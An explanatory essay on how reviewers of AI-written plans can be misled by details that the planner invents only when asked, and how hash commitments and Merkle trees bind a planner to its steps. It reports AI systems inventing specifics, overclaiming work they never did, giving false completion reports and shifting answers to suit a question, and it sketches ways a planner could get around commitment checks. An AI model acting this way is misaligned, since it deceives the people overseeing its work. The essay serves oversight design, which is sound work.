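# Committing to every detail of an AI plan before reviewers choose what to inspect

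## What goes wrong if a plan's details are written only when a reviewer asks?

AI systems that carry out long tasks often write a plan first, and a person approves it before the work starts. Each step gets only a line or two, and the person can ask for more detail about any step that looks risky. Committing to a plan before review is a safeguard that requires the AI system to settle the details of every step before it learns which ones the person will inspect. The idea comes from cryptography, where one party often has to fix a message before another party asks about it. It also draws on the theory of proofs, which studies how a checker can trust a long argument after reading very little of it.

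The *planner* is the AI system that writes the plan and answers questions about it. The *reviewer* is the person or program that decides which steps to inspect and whether to approve the plan. Coding tools already put people in the reviewer's position. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a setting in which Google's command-line coding agent can read code but not change it, and must propose a strategy for the user to review. Anthropic enforces a similar pause, in which its Claude models cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. One of the three steps in Anthropic's sample plan, for a web page where customers look up the status of a claim, reads in full "Panel against the endpoint." The panel is a new part of the website that somebody still has to design.

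Suppose that a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, and that a planner proposes 20 steps. After the reviewer opens step 14, part of the plan might look like this:

- 13\. Copy the order history
- 14\. Check the copied records
  - 14.1 Count the rows of every table in both databases
  - 14.2 Compare the contents of each table, old against new
  - 14.3 Stop and alert the engineer if any table differs
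- 15\. Switch the website to the new database

This is a *plan tree*, in which each step may be divided into smaller steps, and so on, down to steps that the planner does not divide further. Steps 13 and 15 are *collapsed steps*, which means the reviewer sees only their summaries and can ask for the detail. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent system for engineering simulations, also organizes plans this way. It divides a plan into stages and the stages into steps, stores the result as a tree of folders, and starts work only after an engineer approves, so that the engineer can catch a bad modelling choice before many later steps depend on it. This works only if the steps the engineer reads are the planner's actual steps.

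### Two orders of events

Steps 14.1 to 14.3 could have reached the reviewer's screen in two ways. The planner may have written and locked the details of all 20 steps before the reviewer chose step 14. Or it may have written only 20 summary lines, and added 14.1 to 14.3 after the reviewer chose step 14.

If a planner writes a step's detail only after learning that the reviewer will inspect that step, it can fit the detail to the reviewer's question. Inventing the detail at that point is *late fabrication*. The reviewer may see the same text either way, but detail written before the question can't depend on it. Late fabrication doesn't require any intent to deceive. A system that answers every request for detail with plausible detail will fabricate late whenever it hasn't already worked out the detail.

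If a planner writes details only when asked, inspections can't reveal which steps it hadn't planned. Suppose it has thought through only 12 of its 20 steps. If it must submit every detail before a reviewer picks a step at random, the reviewer has an 8 in 20 chance of finding that step blank. If it can write the details after the reviewer picks, it can fill in the chosen step, so the reviewer never finds a blank, however many steps were left unplanned.

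Designers of AI agents have run into a similar effect inside a single model. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that lists ways a proposed change could go wrong and then tests for them. Its designers argue that when a model does both at once, it tends to raise only the worries it expects to settle easily, and the tests end up shaping its suspicions. They therefore make the model write down its suspicions before it runs any tests. This is a rationale for a design, not a measurement of how planners behave in front of reviewers, but an author who already knows what the test will be can similarly write to suit it.

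Writing details late is not always a fault. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a planner in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The planner splits a chore into a few broad subgoals and tags each one as a single action or as something for a lower-level agent to break down. Later subgoals have access to the results of earlier ones. When the top-level plan is finished, the details of the subgoals left for the lower-level agent do not exist yet, so nobody is hiding them. A problem arises if a reviewer opens one of these subgoals early and gets a confident list of actions, because the request produced that list.

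### The prime-number example

Making up details late does the most harm when each answer fits its own question but the answers are inconsistent with each other. There is a small, clear example in research on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the method with people in place of the AI systems. One debater was honest and the other argued for a wrong answer (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Their debates work much like a plan tree. A debater supports a claim with a few smaller claims, the opponent objects to one of them, and the next round is only about that objection. The judge then decides the whole debate on the narrow claim where it ends.

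In one illustration, a dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are only 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into 3 primes "between 0 and 5" and 2 primes "between 5 and 10", then waits for the opponent to challenge one of them. If the opponent challenges the lower half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the upper half, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct and matches the claimed count, because 5 is on the boundary and the debater counts it in whichever half the opponent has challenged.

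No single reading of "between" makes both the two counts and their sum correct. If 5 belongs to both halves, each count is right, but their sum counts 5 twice. If 5 belongs to only one half, adding the counts is valid, but the count for the other half is wrong by one. A judge who checks only one half sees a correct answer, whichever half it is. Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a debater makes an ambiguous claim and chooses its meaning after seeing the objection. One reading is true but does not support the conclusion, and the other supports the conclusion but is false.

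In a case this simple, the honest debater can just ask which reading the other one means. The problem arises when a claim has more ambiguities than the debaters can resolve in the space the judge has time to read. At least two readings will then always remain, and the dishonest debater can wait to choose between them. To address this, the team let each side question separate copies of the other, which pushes a debater to settle every detail in advance. Fixing the text beforehand also encourages this, though how well it works depends on whether the fixed text specifies what "between" means.

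The database plan leaves many such details open. If a reviewer asks how step 14 guards against lost records, the planner may write that the website stays offline for six hours while a program compares every record. If the reviewer instead asks how step 15 affects customers, the planner may write that they lose service for ten minutes. Each is a good answer to its question, but no single plan can include both. A reviewer who inspects only one of the steps cannot notice the contradiction.

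A reviewer who opens both might notice, but the evidence on how people review AI work is not encouraging. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. Several assumed the agent's plan accurately represented its work, and checked the plan because reading the code took too long. They also skimmed summaries and rationales for anything odd, and some asked the agent for new material to help them review, such as a diagram of how data flows through a change. The agent produces that kind of detail only after the reviewer asks. This is fairly safe for finished code, because anyone can compare the diagram with the code. When a step hasn't been carried out, there is no finished work to compare the new detail with.

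In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check visibly fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. People readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. The tasks were in Python, so the result applies to plans only by analogy. But details that a planner writes to satisfy a particular question are close to the silent case, because they contain nothing that fails visibly.

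### Missing, altered and false detail

The detail a planner shows a reviewer can have three different problems, which are easy to confuse because each makes the detail untrustworthy.

The detail may be *missing*, meaning that nothing existed behind the summary until the reviewer asked. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives an example from outside planning. It tested a GPT-4o banking assistant that had been set up so that it could not do what the customer wanted, with a second model playing an increasingly frustrated customer. The assistant's instructions described one customer-records screen with a loading indicator. Under pressure, the assistant explained that the records system was handing over to a "billing module" and that a timing problem had slowed the hand-over, though it had no information about any such module. No inventions of this kind appeared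 in 360 turns while the assistant still had honest ways out, such as referring the customer elsewhere. With those ways closed off, inventions appeared in 6 of 8 long sessions. The study tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the case does show that a model can fluently supply specifics that have no basis.

Even when no one applies pressure, an agent can write a summary of work it hasn't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and report on them. In 67.9% of runs, they never opened at least one of the required files. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The line "reviewed all files" in such a report is like a collapsed plan step that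 has no work behind it for the unopened files.

The detail may be *altered*, meaning that the planner had already worked out a step but replaced it when the reviewer asked about it. For example, the planner's own version of step 14 might delete the old tables before comparing anything, to save storage, and the planner might swap in the careful version when the request arrives. Existing tools give partial protection at best. *Plover* (2026), an interface for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, divides a plan into completed steps, which no later update may change, and pending steps, which stay open to revision. Plans need revising, so this is sensible, but a reviewer who approves a plan before the work begins sees only pending steps. Anthropic's tool logs the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it, which exposes changes to the written plan but not to detail that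 was never written into it.

When details are written only on request, a reviewer cannot tell whether the planner is making up a detail it had never decided or replacing one it had. The dishonest debater may never have decided where 5 belongs, or may have decided and then changed the answer, and the judge sees the same list either way.

Or the detail may be false from the start, even if the planner wrote it early and never changed it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. One case they studied in depth was a database migration. Newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables were all supposed to have the same indexes, the structures that make searches fast. Two tests passed, and the agent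 announced that all tasks were complete. But its code stopped early for tables whose keys already combined several columns, so any such table that lacked its indexes never got them back. The agent made this false claim before anyone questioned it, and committing to it in advance would not have made it true.

Unlike a plan, a report on finished work can be checked against a log of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with that log, and it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when the same model was simply asked to look for them. A reviewer of a plan can ask whether a step makes sense and whether it agrees with the other steps, but both checks are much weaker if the planner can still change its answers.

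Requiring the planner to commit first is meant to prevent missing and altered details. The planner must write details for every step before the reviewer chooses which to inspect, and must not change them afterward. Those details could still be false, so the content of the steps also needs to be checked.

A *commitment* is a short value that the planner publishes first, fixing the longer text it can reveal later. A *spot-check* examines only a few steps, usually picked at random. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a proof written so that a checker who reads only a few random places in it will catch any false claim with high probability.

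## Do AI models have the hidden steps worked out before they are asked?

When an AI planner shows a reviewer the line "Check the copied records" with nothing underneath, it may have already worked out the smaller steps, or it may have only the line. Asking for the details doesn't reveal which, because the answer reads the same either way. Researchers have studied a simpler case, in which a language model chooses one thing, such as a number, keeps it secret and answers questions about it. If a model can't hold on to a single number, a reviewer has little reason to assume that it has already worked out the details of 20 steps.

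### Keeping one number secret

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) began *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* with a guessing game. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the model replies that it has one. The user then asks about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 3?", and the model answers yes or no. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten possible questions and recorded how often the model said yes.

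Those ten rates must add up to 1 if the model picks a number before it sees the question and then answers honestly. Let p(3) be the probability that it picks 3. It says yes to "Is it 3?" exactly when it picked 3, so its rate of yes answers to that question is p(3). The same holds for the other nine numbers. Since the model always picks exactly one number, p(1) + p(2) + … + p(10) = 1. This is true even if the model favors some numbers or always picks 7, in which case the rate is 1 for 7 and 0 for the others. Apart from sampling noise, the sum can differ from 1 only if the model made no choice, its choice depended on the question, or it answered untruthfully.

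Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2024 and the first months of 2025. These are the sums for 11 of them:

| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
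| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

A sum of 0 means that the model never said yes in 2,000 conversations, although in each one it had supposedly picked a number. (The full list also gives o1-mini a sum of −0.005, which must be a slip, because a rate can't be negative.)

Three of the sums are close to 1, but a model can reach 1 by accident. A model that had picked a number would give 1 whatever the range of numbers, so Huang and colleagues varied the range for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, so the model said yes to most guesses. It was 1.6 for 1 to 5, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Their explanation is that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right, and with many numbers to choose from, a guess is usually wrong. The test assumes honest answers, so a model that picked a number and then denied it would also score 0, but that would not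 explain why the sum depends so strongly on the range.

A longer game tested whether the answers at least stay consistent with each other. The model privately picks an object, and the user asks up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. The game ends when no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers so far. GPT-4o-mini lasted 41 questions on average, and none of its 200 games reached 250. GPT-4o averaged 75, and 13.5% of its games reached 250. These figures are historical, since both models date from 2024 and newer ones have long replaced them.

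The games are also harder to interpret than the sums. When Huang and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 27.5% of games. They take this improvement as confirmation that the missing memory is the main bottleneck. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in the other 145 of 200 games, even though it could see the object's name. Much of the failure must therefore come from careless comparison, which would also cause errors in the answers of a planner that had written everything down.

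Their last experiment uses a number trick like those stage magicians perform. The user tells the model to think of four numbers, copy them, shuffle them in prescribed ways, set one aside and discard others until one is left. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number always equals the one set aside. Models that answered directly rarely got this right. The largest Llama model succeeded 26% of the time, and every version of GPT-4o succeeded less than 3% of the time. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often did far better. o3-mini succeeded 96.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 100%.

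Those high scores are not evidence that the reasoning models had four numbers in mind from the start. The trick works for any four numbers, so a model can invent them when the final question arrives, follow the instructions and answer correctly. A planner that reasons well can likewise invent the detail of step 14 on request and check that it fits everything already on the page, so better reasoning makes late fabrication harder to notice.

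### Whether a later answer can reveal an earlier choice

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps the same secret choice throughout a conversation. One model secretly picks one of ten numbers or objects, and a second model tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had picked. The reported pick changed at least once in nearly every dialogue. GPT-4o's reported pick changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the object game. Models that reason before answering did no better overall. Luo and colleagues found the choice stable only when the conversation included it.

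They read these reports as a view of the model's internal belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) disputes that with a thought experiment. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal state at any point depends only on the text so far. Suppose a user asks it to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks, "Which number did you choose?" Suppose someone replays this game many times, allowing randomness only in the final answer. The answers may be 7, 3 and 9. But the model was in the same state in every game until it gave that answer, so it cannot have been holding 7 in one game and 3 in another.

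Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice. On this account, a model that reports picking 7 and later reports 3 may never have chosen 7 at all. For a reviewer, this is more troubling than the model changing its choice. If this reading is right, giving the same detail every time doesn't prove that a planner had it before the first request.

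Shkolnikov argues that evidence of a model holding something back would have to come from inside the model, not from asking it, but does not claim that models can never do this.

### Why a chat transcript can't store a secret choice

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Hangman hosted by Google's Gemini 3 on November 25, 2025, in which the researchers tried to guess a hidden word letter by letter. Gemini displays a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", and it gave the researchers six blanks. When they asked whether the word had an A, the next summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A.

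Gemini had chosen a word in its private reasoning, but the system did not carry that reasoning over to the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues prove that no strategy could have made up for the loss. They consider an agent whose reply depends only on the visible conversation H and the new question x, possibly with some randomness. Suppose GALAXY and JUNGLE both still fit H, and x is "Is there an A?" The rules require "yes" if the word is GALAXY and "no" if it is JUNGLE. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent has the same chance of answering "yes" in each and cannot be certain to answer correctly in both. Unless the visible conversation determines the secret, then, the answers don't depend on a fixed secret.

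The proof concerns choices that could have turned out differently. An agent that always used the same word would have no trouble, because it could arrive at that word again on every turn. Some models come close to this. When Baldelli and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reveal its secret word, it answered "planet" far more often than any other word.

Plans contain both sorts of detail. If step 13 is "Copy the order history" and the database has only one table of orders, the planner can work out which table to copy whenever anyone asks, and the answer will always be the same. But whether the website stays offline for six hours or ten minutes is a choice. If the planner hasn't recorded that choice where it can reread it, it will have to choose again when the reviewer asks.

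### Testing private notes

Baldelli and colleagues also measured how much a private record helps. They used Hangman and a game in which the agent plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. After four turns they split the conversation into separate copies. In one copy they asked the agent to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the answers so far. The agent passed only if it said yes to the revealed secret and no to the rest, and had not given the secret away earlier. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of agent, model and task. A reviewer could question separate copies of a planner in the same way.

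The table shows the percentage of games that four kinds of agent passed. The plain model sees only the conversation. The second agent keeps all of its private reasoning from earlier turns. The other two keep a short private note instead. In one, a fixed procedure rewrites the note after every turn, and in the other, the model decides when to update it.

| Task and model | Plain model | Keeps all reasoning | Note rewritten every turn | Note updated when the model chooses |
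|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 50 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 72 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 78 |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 | 46 |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 | 50 |
| Illness, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Illness, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 | 26 |

The plain models almost always failed. Writing the secret down helped greatly in Hangman, and a note of under 100 tokens did about as well as keeping all the reasoning, which took roughly ten times as much space. Four existing memory systems for AI agents scored between 0 and 14% in Hangman. They store the messages between the two sides, which never included the secret.

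Results were worse in the illness game. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of its games with any method. It tended to name the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure. That weakness matters little for plans, since a reviewer would want the planner to reveal its details. Qwen3 235B's 56% with a rewritten note is more worrying, because the same model scored 100% in Hangman with the same kind of note. The last column is also worrying, because Qwen3 32B scored only 12% in Hangman when it had to decide for itself what to save. A planner with a private notebook may not write the important things in it.

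In the illness game, the plain GPT-OSS models often denied every candidate, including the one they had revealed. In Hangman, the plain GPT-OSS 120B often agreed to several different words. A planner that behaved as it did in Hangman would agree that step 14 includes a backup if the reviewer asked about backups, or a count of every row if the reviewer asked about that instead.

A planner can avoid missing details by writing a note before the reviewer asks, but the note doesn't stop it from changing details later. In these tests, the agent's own software replaced the most successful notes in full after every turn. A planner with such a note could write step 14 to delete the old tables first in one version and compare them first in the next, and the reviewer would see neither version until they asked.

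### What models do when someone questions them

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the opening of the Hangman game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both said they had thought of a word. Asked about the letter A, GPT-5.1 answered no and Claude answered yes. When asked whether the word appeared anywhere in the conversation, all three systems said it didn't. Gemini offered to restart the game and first publish a short code computed from the word, so that it could not change the word later. These are single conversations, and the researchers' last question strongly suggested the answer, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

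In 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 described actions it had not taken. The banking assistant similarly invented a "billing module" for a frustrated customer. These systems did not need a motive to deceive. They were asked for specific details and produced specific details, and a planner that has to expand a collapsed step is in the same position.

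A reviewer can ask the planner whether it had worked out a step beforehand, and training can make the reply more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* summarizes the results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, meaning invented facts. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, and falsely confessed to inventing something in 11%.

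That is a good rate of admission, and asking does no harm. But the model writes its confession after the reviewer asks, just as it writes the detail. According to the same summary, models won't confess to behavior they don't know is wrong, and a model may not see filling in a step as wrong when the reviewer asked for it.

### Planning ahead within one answer

However, interpretability researchers, who study the internal activity of models, have found good evidence that models look ahead as they write. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it has candidates for the rhyming word active at the line break, before it writes the line that will end with that word. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts this kind of work, which traces the steps of a computation inside the model, among the strongest evidence for planning.

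A model can contain information about a later word without using it, so finding that information does not show that the model is planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore requires that some internal feature represent the later word and that this feature also influence the words before it. In the rhyming example, the feature must affect the middle of the line as well as the end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information that a researcher can detect and places in the model where changing the information changes the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that planning in this sense increases with model size, so results from small models may understate how much the largest ones plan.

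How far ahead models plan depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained either on sentences generated from grammatical rules or on finding a path between two fixed points. In the sentences, the models' early computation was less and less related to words further along, while in path finding it contained a good deal of information about later points on the path. A plan with a fixed goal is more like path finding, which gives some reason to think that a model has already worked out some of the later steps when it writes "15. Switch the website to the new database".

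However, the planning distances are short. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a test in which a Llama model and a Qwen model wrote random sequences. Their internal activity contained information about coming items, but much less about those further off. As more text accumulated, the models' plans became more definite and their activity predicted coming items far better, accounting for nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and close to all of it for Qwen.

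There is also direct evidence that a model can hold information without stating it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The researchers applied it to twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it. The word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, yet the tool could recover it from the models' activity while they were still reading the user's question. These secrets came from training, so they were available in every conversation. A planner's decision about how long the website stays offline is not permanently stored in the model in this way.

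### Systems that keep their reasoning between turns

The private reasoning a planner does while writing a 20-line summary helps the reviewer only if the planner can still access it when the reviewer asks about step 14. Baldelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that standard chat systems discard private reasoning after each turn. Some newer systems keep it.

According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, those released before GPT-5.6 by default keep the visible messages from earlier turns but not the reasoning. GPT-5.6 models keep the earlier reasoning by default, and GPT-6.1 Sol can also keep it. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists the feature for GPT-6 as well. Anthropic made a similar change somewhat earlier. A Hacker News commenter quotes its documentation as saying that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those two lines keep all earlier reasoning, while older ones keep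 only the reasoning from the last turn.

These systems are close to the agent in the second column of the table, which passed 82 to 98% of its Hangman games. If a planner built on one of them worked out steps 14.1 to 14.3 while drafting the plan, it can look them up in its kept reasoning when the reviewer opens step 14. Missing detail is therefore less likely than the Hangman results for plain models would suggest, but not necessarily rare, because the planner may have given step 14 no thought beyond its summary line. The 16% and 54% results in the illness game also show that a model can have its earlier reasoning and still answer inconsistently.

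The reasoning can also be lost partway through. OpenAI's models can reuse it only within one model family, so a planner that starts on GPT-5.5 and continues on GPT-5.6 loses it. With Claude, the developer's program must send the reasoning back on every turn. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that some Claude models cannot read each other's reasoning, in which case the system leaves it out and Claude answers without it. In either case, a reviewer would see an ordinary answer.

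In a help article also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic describes how it encrypts each block of reasoning and ties it to the conversation that came before. If anyone has since edited the earlier messages, the system returns an error or drops the block. This applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced the check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. When a reviewer asks about a plan, a record of the planner's thinking already exists, and the planner cannot quietly rewrite it. But the reviewer cannot read the record, and neither company offers a way to open the part about step 14 and compare it with the answer on the screen.

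## How can a planner be bound to steps that nobody has read yet?

The simplest way, which needs no cryptography, is to collect the whole plan before the review starts. The review software requests the details of every step from the planner, saves them where the planner cannot change them, and only then lets the reviewer choose what to inspect. When the reviewer opens step 14 of the database plan, the software shows the saved text, so if the planner never worked out that step, the reviewer finds a blank.

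Binding a planner to unread steps requires a copy of the plan that the planner cannot change. An agent that keeps its plan in its working folder can rewrite that file as easily as any other.

For most plans a saved copy is enough, since even a million steps of 500 characters each take up only 500 megabytes. But sometimes the reviewer must not see all of the text, perhaps because some steps contain passwords or describe an unfixed security hole. Sending everything is also a burden if the steps include large files. And a copy in the company's own records convinces only people who trust the company. If the migration loses customer data, an outside auditor will want to know that nobody rewrote the plan afterward. In these cases the planner can hand over a commitment instead of the text.

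### Committing to one step

A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, its *hash*. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 32 bytes whether the text is a single word or a whole library. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character produces an unrelated hash. SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions, came out of a public competition that the US standards agency NIST opened in November 2007, as Chang, Perlner and colleagues recount in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*.

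Commitments rely on two properties of cryptographic hash functions. *Preimage resistance* means that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a text that produces it. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

With a hash function H, the planner can commit to a step and open it later. The procedure, known as *commit-and-reveal*, goes like this:

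1. The planner writes the detail of the step, m.
2. Its software draws a random string r, the *salt*, which is 32 bytes long.
3. The software computes c = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and sends c to the reviewer. This is the commitment.
4. The reviewer stores c and then asks to see the step.
5. The planner sends r and m. The reviewer's software hashes them and checks that the result equals c.

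The reviewer learns nothing useful until the planner sends r and m, and by then the planner can no longer change m. Ordinary software has to compute the hash, because a language model working unaided will probably get it wrong, and the check would then fail even if the planner was honest.

The salt is needed because short texts are easy to guess. In the Hangman game described earlier, Gemini offered to publish a short code computed from its secret word. If that code had been a plain hash, anyone could have hashed every word in a dictionary and looked for the match. Plans also contain plenty of guessable text, such as a step 15 that reads "Keep the website offline for 10 minutes." There are only 1,440 whole-minute durations up to a day, and a laptop can hash all of them in well under a second. With a random 32-byte salt in front of the text, anyone guessing would also have to find the salt,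 which has about 10^77 possible values.

The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a planner could commit to the salt "k7Q2" followed by "Do not delete the old tables" and later claim that the salt was "k7Q2Do not ". The joined string is the same, so the hash still matches, but the step now reads "delete the old tables".

A commitment is *binding* if the planner cannot open it to a different text. In the scheme above, opening c to a second text would require two different inputs with the same hash, so binding depends on collision resistance. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes. But the best known way to find one for SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

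A commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the text to someone who has not seen the opening. This requires a random salt and a slightly stronger property than preimage resistance, because a hash function could prevent anyone from recovering the whole text and still reveal its first word. Cryptographers therefore assume that the hash looks random to anyone who doesn't know the salt.

The two properties can fail separately. With MD5, an old hash function, researchers can produce two files with the same hash in seconds, but nobody has a practical way to recover a text from its hash. A planner that used MD5 could keep its steps secret and still prepare two versions of them with the same hash.

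No commitment can both hide the text and bind the planner if each side has unlimited computing power. If only one text fits the commitment, an opponent can find it by trying every text and salt. If several texts fit, the planner can find another and substitute it. In practice nobody has that much power, and a salted hash gives both properties well enough.

In plan review, the binding property of a commitment protects the reviewer, while the hiding property protects the plan's owner. Hiding matters mainly when the commitment goes to outsiders.

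### A Merkle tree for eight steps

The planner could send one salted 32-byte hash per step. That is 640 bytes for 20 steps but 32 megabytes for a million, and the reviewer will inspect only a few steps. A Merkle tree commits the planner to every step with a single hash.

Suppose that a smaller version of the migration has eight steps, and that step 5 is "Check the copied records." The planner's software hashes each step with its own salt, which gives the eight *leaves* of the tree, h1 to h8. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes again, until one hash is left:

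```
                         root
                 /                  \
            h1234                    h5678
           /     \                  /     \
        h12       h34            h56       h78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1    h2  h3    h4       h5    h6  h7    h8
```

The last hash is the *root*, and the planner sends it to the reviewer before the reviewer picks a step. To open step 5, the planner sends the text and salt of that step and three more hashes, h6, h78 and h1234. Each is the *sibling* of a hash on the path from step 5 up to the root, meaning the other half of its pair. The reviewer's software then computes:

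- h5 = H(salt ‖ text of step 5)
- h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
- h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the last value equals the root that the reviewer stored, the text is the one the planner committed to. The reviewer has seen only three hashes covering the other seven steps. Opening step 5 reveals one of them, h6, and without a salt the reviewer could test guesses about step 6 against it, which is another reason to salt every step.

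Lecture notes from Stanford prove that a Merkle tree is binding if its hash function, H, is collision-resistant. Suppose a planner could open step 5 as either "compare every record" or "count the rows," with both calculations ending at the same root. If the inputs to H in the last line of each calculation differ, the planner has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If they are the same, both calculations used the same h5678, and the same reasoning applies one level down. If no level gives a collision, both calculations used the same h5. But h5 is then the hash of two different texts, which is also a collision.

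The number of sibling hashes grows very slowly, because doubling the number of steps adds only one level to the tree. With 32-byte hashes, the costs are:

| Steps in the plan | Sibling hashes to open one step | Size of those hashes | Size of a full list of leaf hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | 256 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes | 33 kilobytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes | 34 megabytes |

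A planner with about a million steps can therefore open any one of them with 640 bytes of hashes. Building the tree takes about two million hash calculations, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Writing the million steps takes much more work.

The Stanford notes also explain what goes wrong without the root. If a verifier names the places it wants to read in a long proof and the prover sends only those, the prover can choose contents that pass. Kilian's protocol starts with a Merkle root to prevent this kind of late fabrication.

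### Committing to the numbering and shape of the plan

The four formulas above still let a planner cheat. When the reviewer asks for step 5, the formulas don't require the planner to use the fifth leaf. If the planner is allowed to specify which sibling goes on the left and which on the right, it can open step 6 and present it as step 5.

The reviewer's software should use the step number to work out the left-right order of the hashes. At each level, the hash computed so far goes on the left if the number is odd and on the right if it is even, and the software then halves the number, rounding up. For step 5, the numbers are 5, 3 and 2, so the hash goes left, left, then right. Each numbered position then has exactly one leaf. Including the number in the leaf's hash also helps, because it prevents the same leaf from being used in two positions.

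Leaves and the hashes above them should also use different calculations. Otherwise the root of the eight-step plan is also a valid root for a four-step plan in which the "text" of each step is two hashes joined together. That text looks like gibberish, but a planner could pass it off as an encoded attachment. The usual remedy is to put a 0 in front of the input to each leaf and a 1 in front of the input to each higher hash, which gives h5 = H(0 ‖ 5 ‖ salt ‖ text) and h56 = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6).

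Committing to a plan tree is more complicated because its steps contain smaller steps. If the planner lists all the steps in a row, labels each with its address, such as 14.2, and builds a Merkle tree over the list, it can put two leaves labeled 14.2 in different places, one careful and one quick, and point the reviewer to whichever suits the question.

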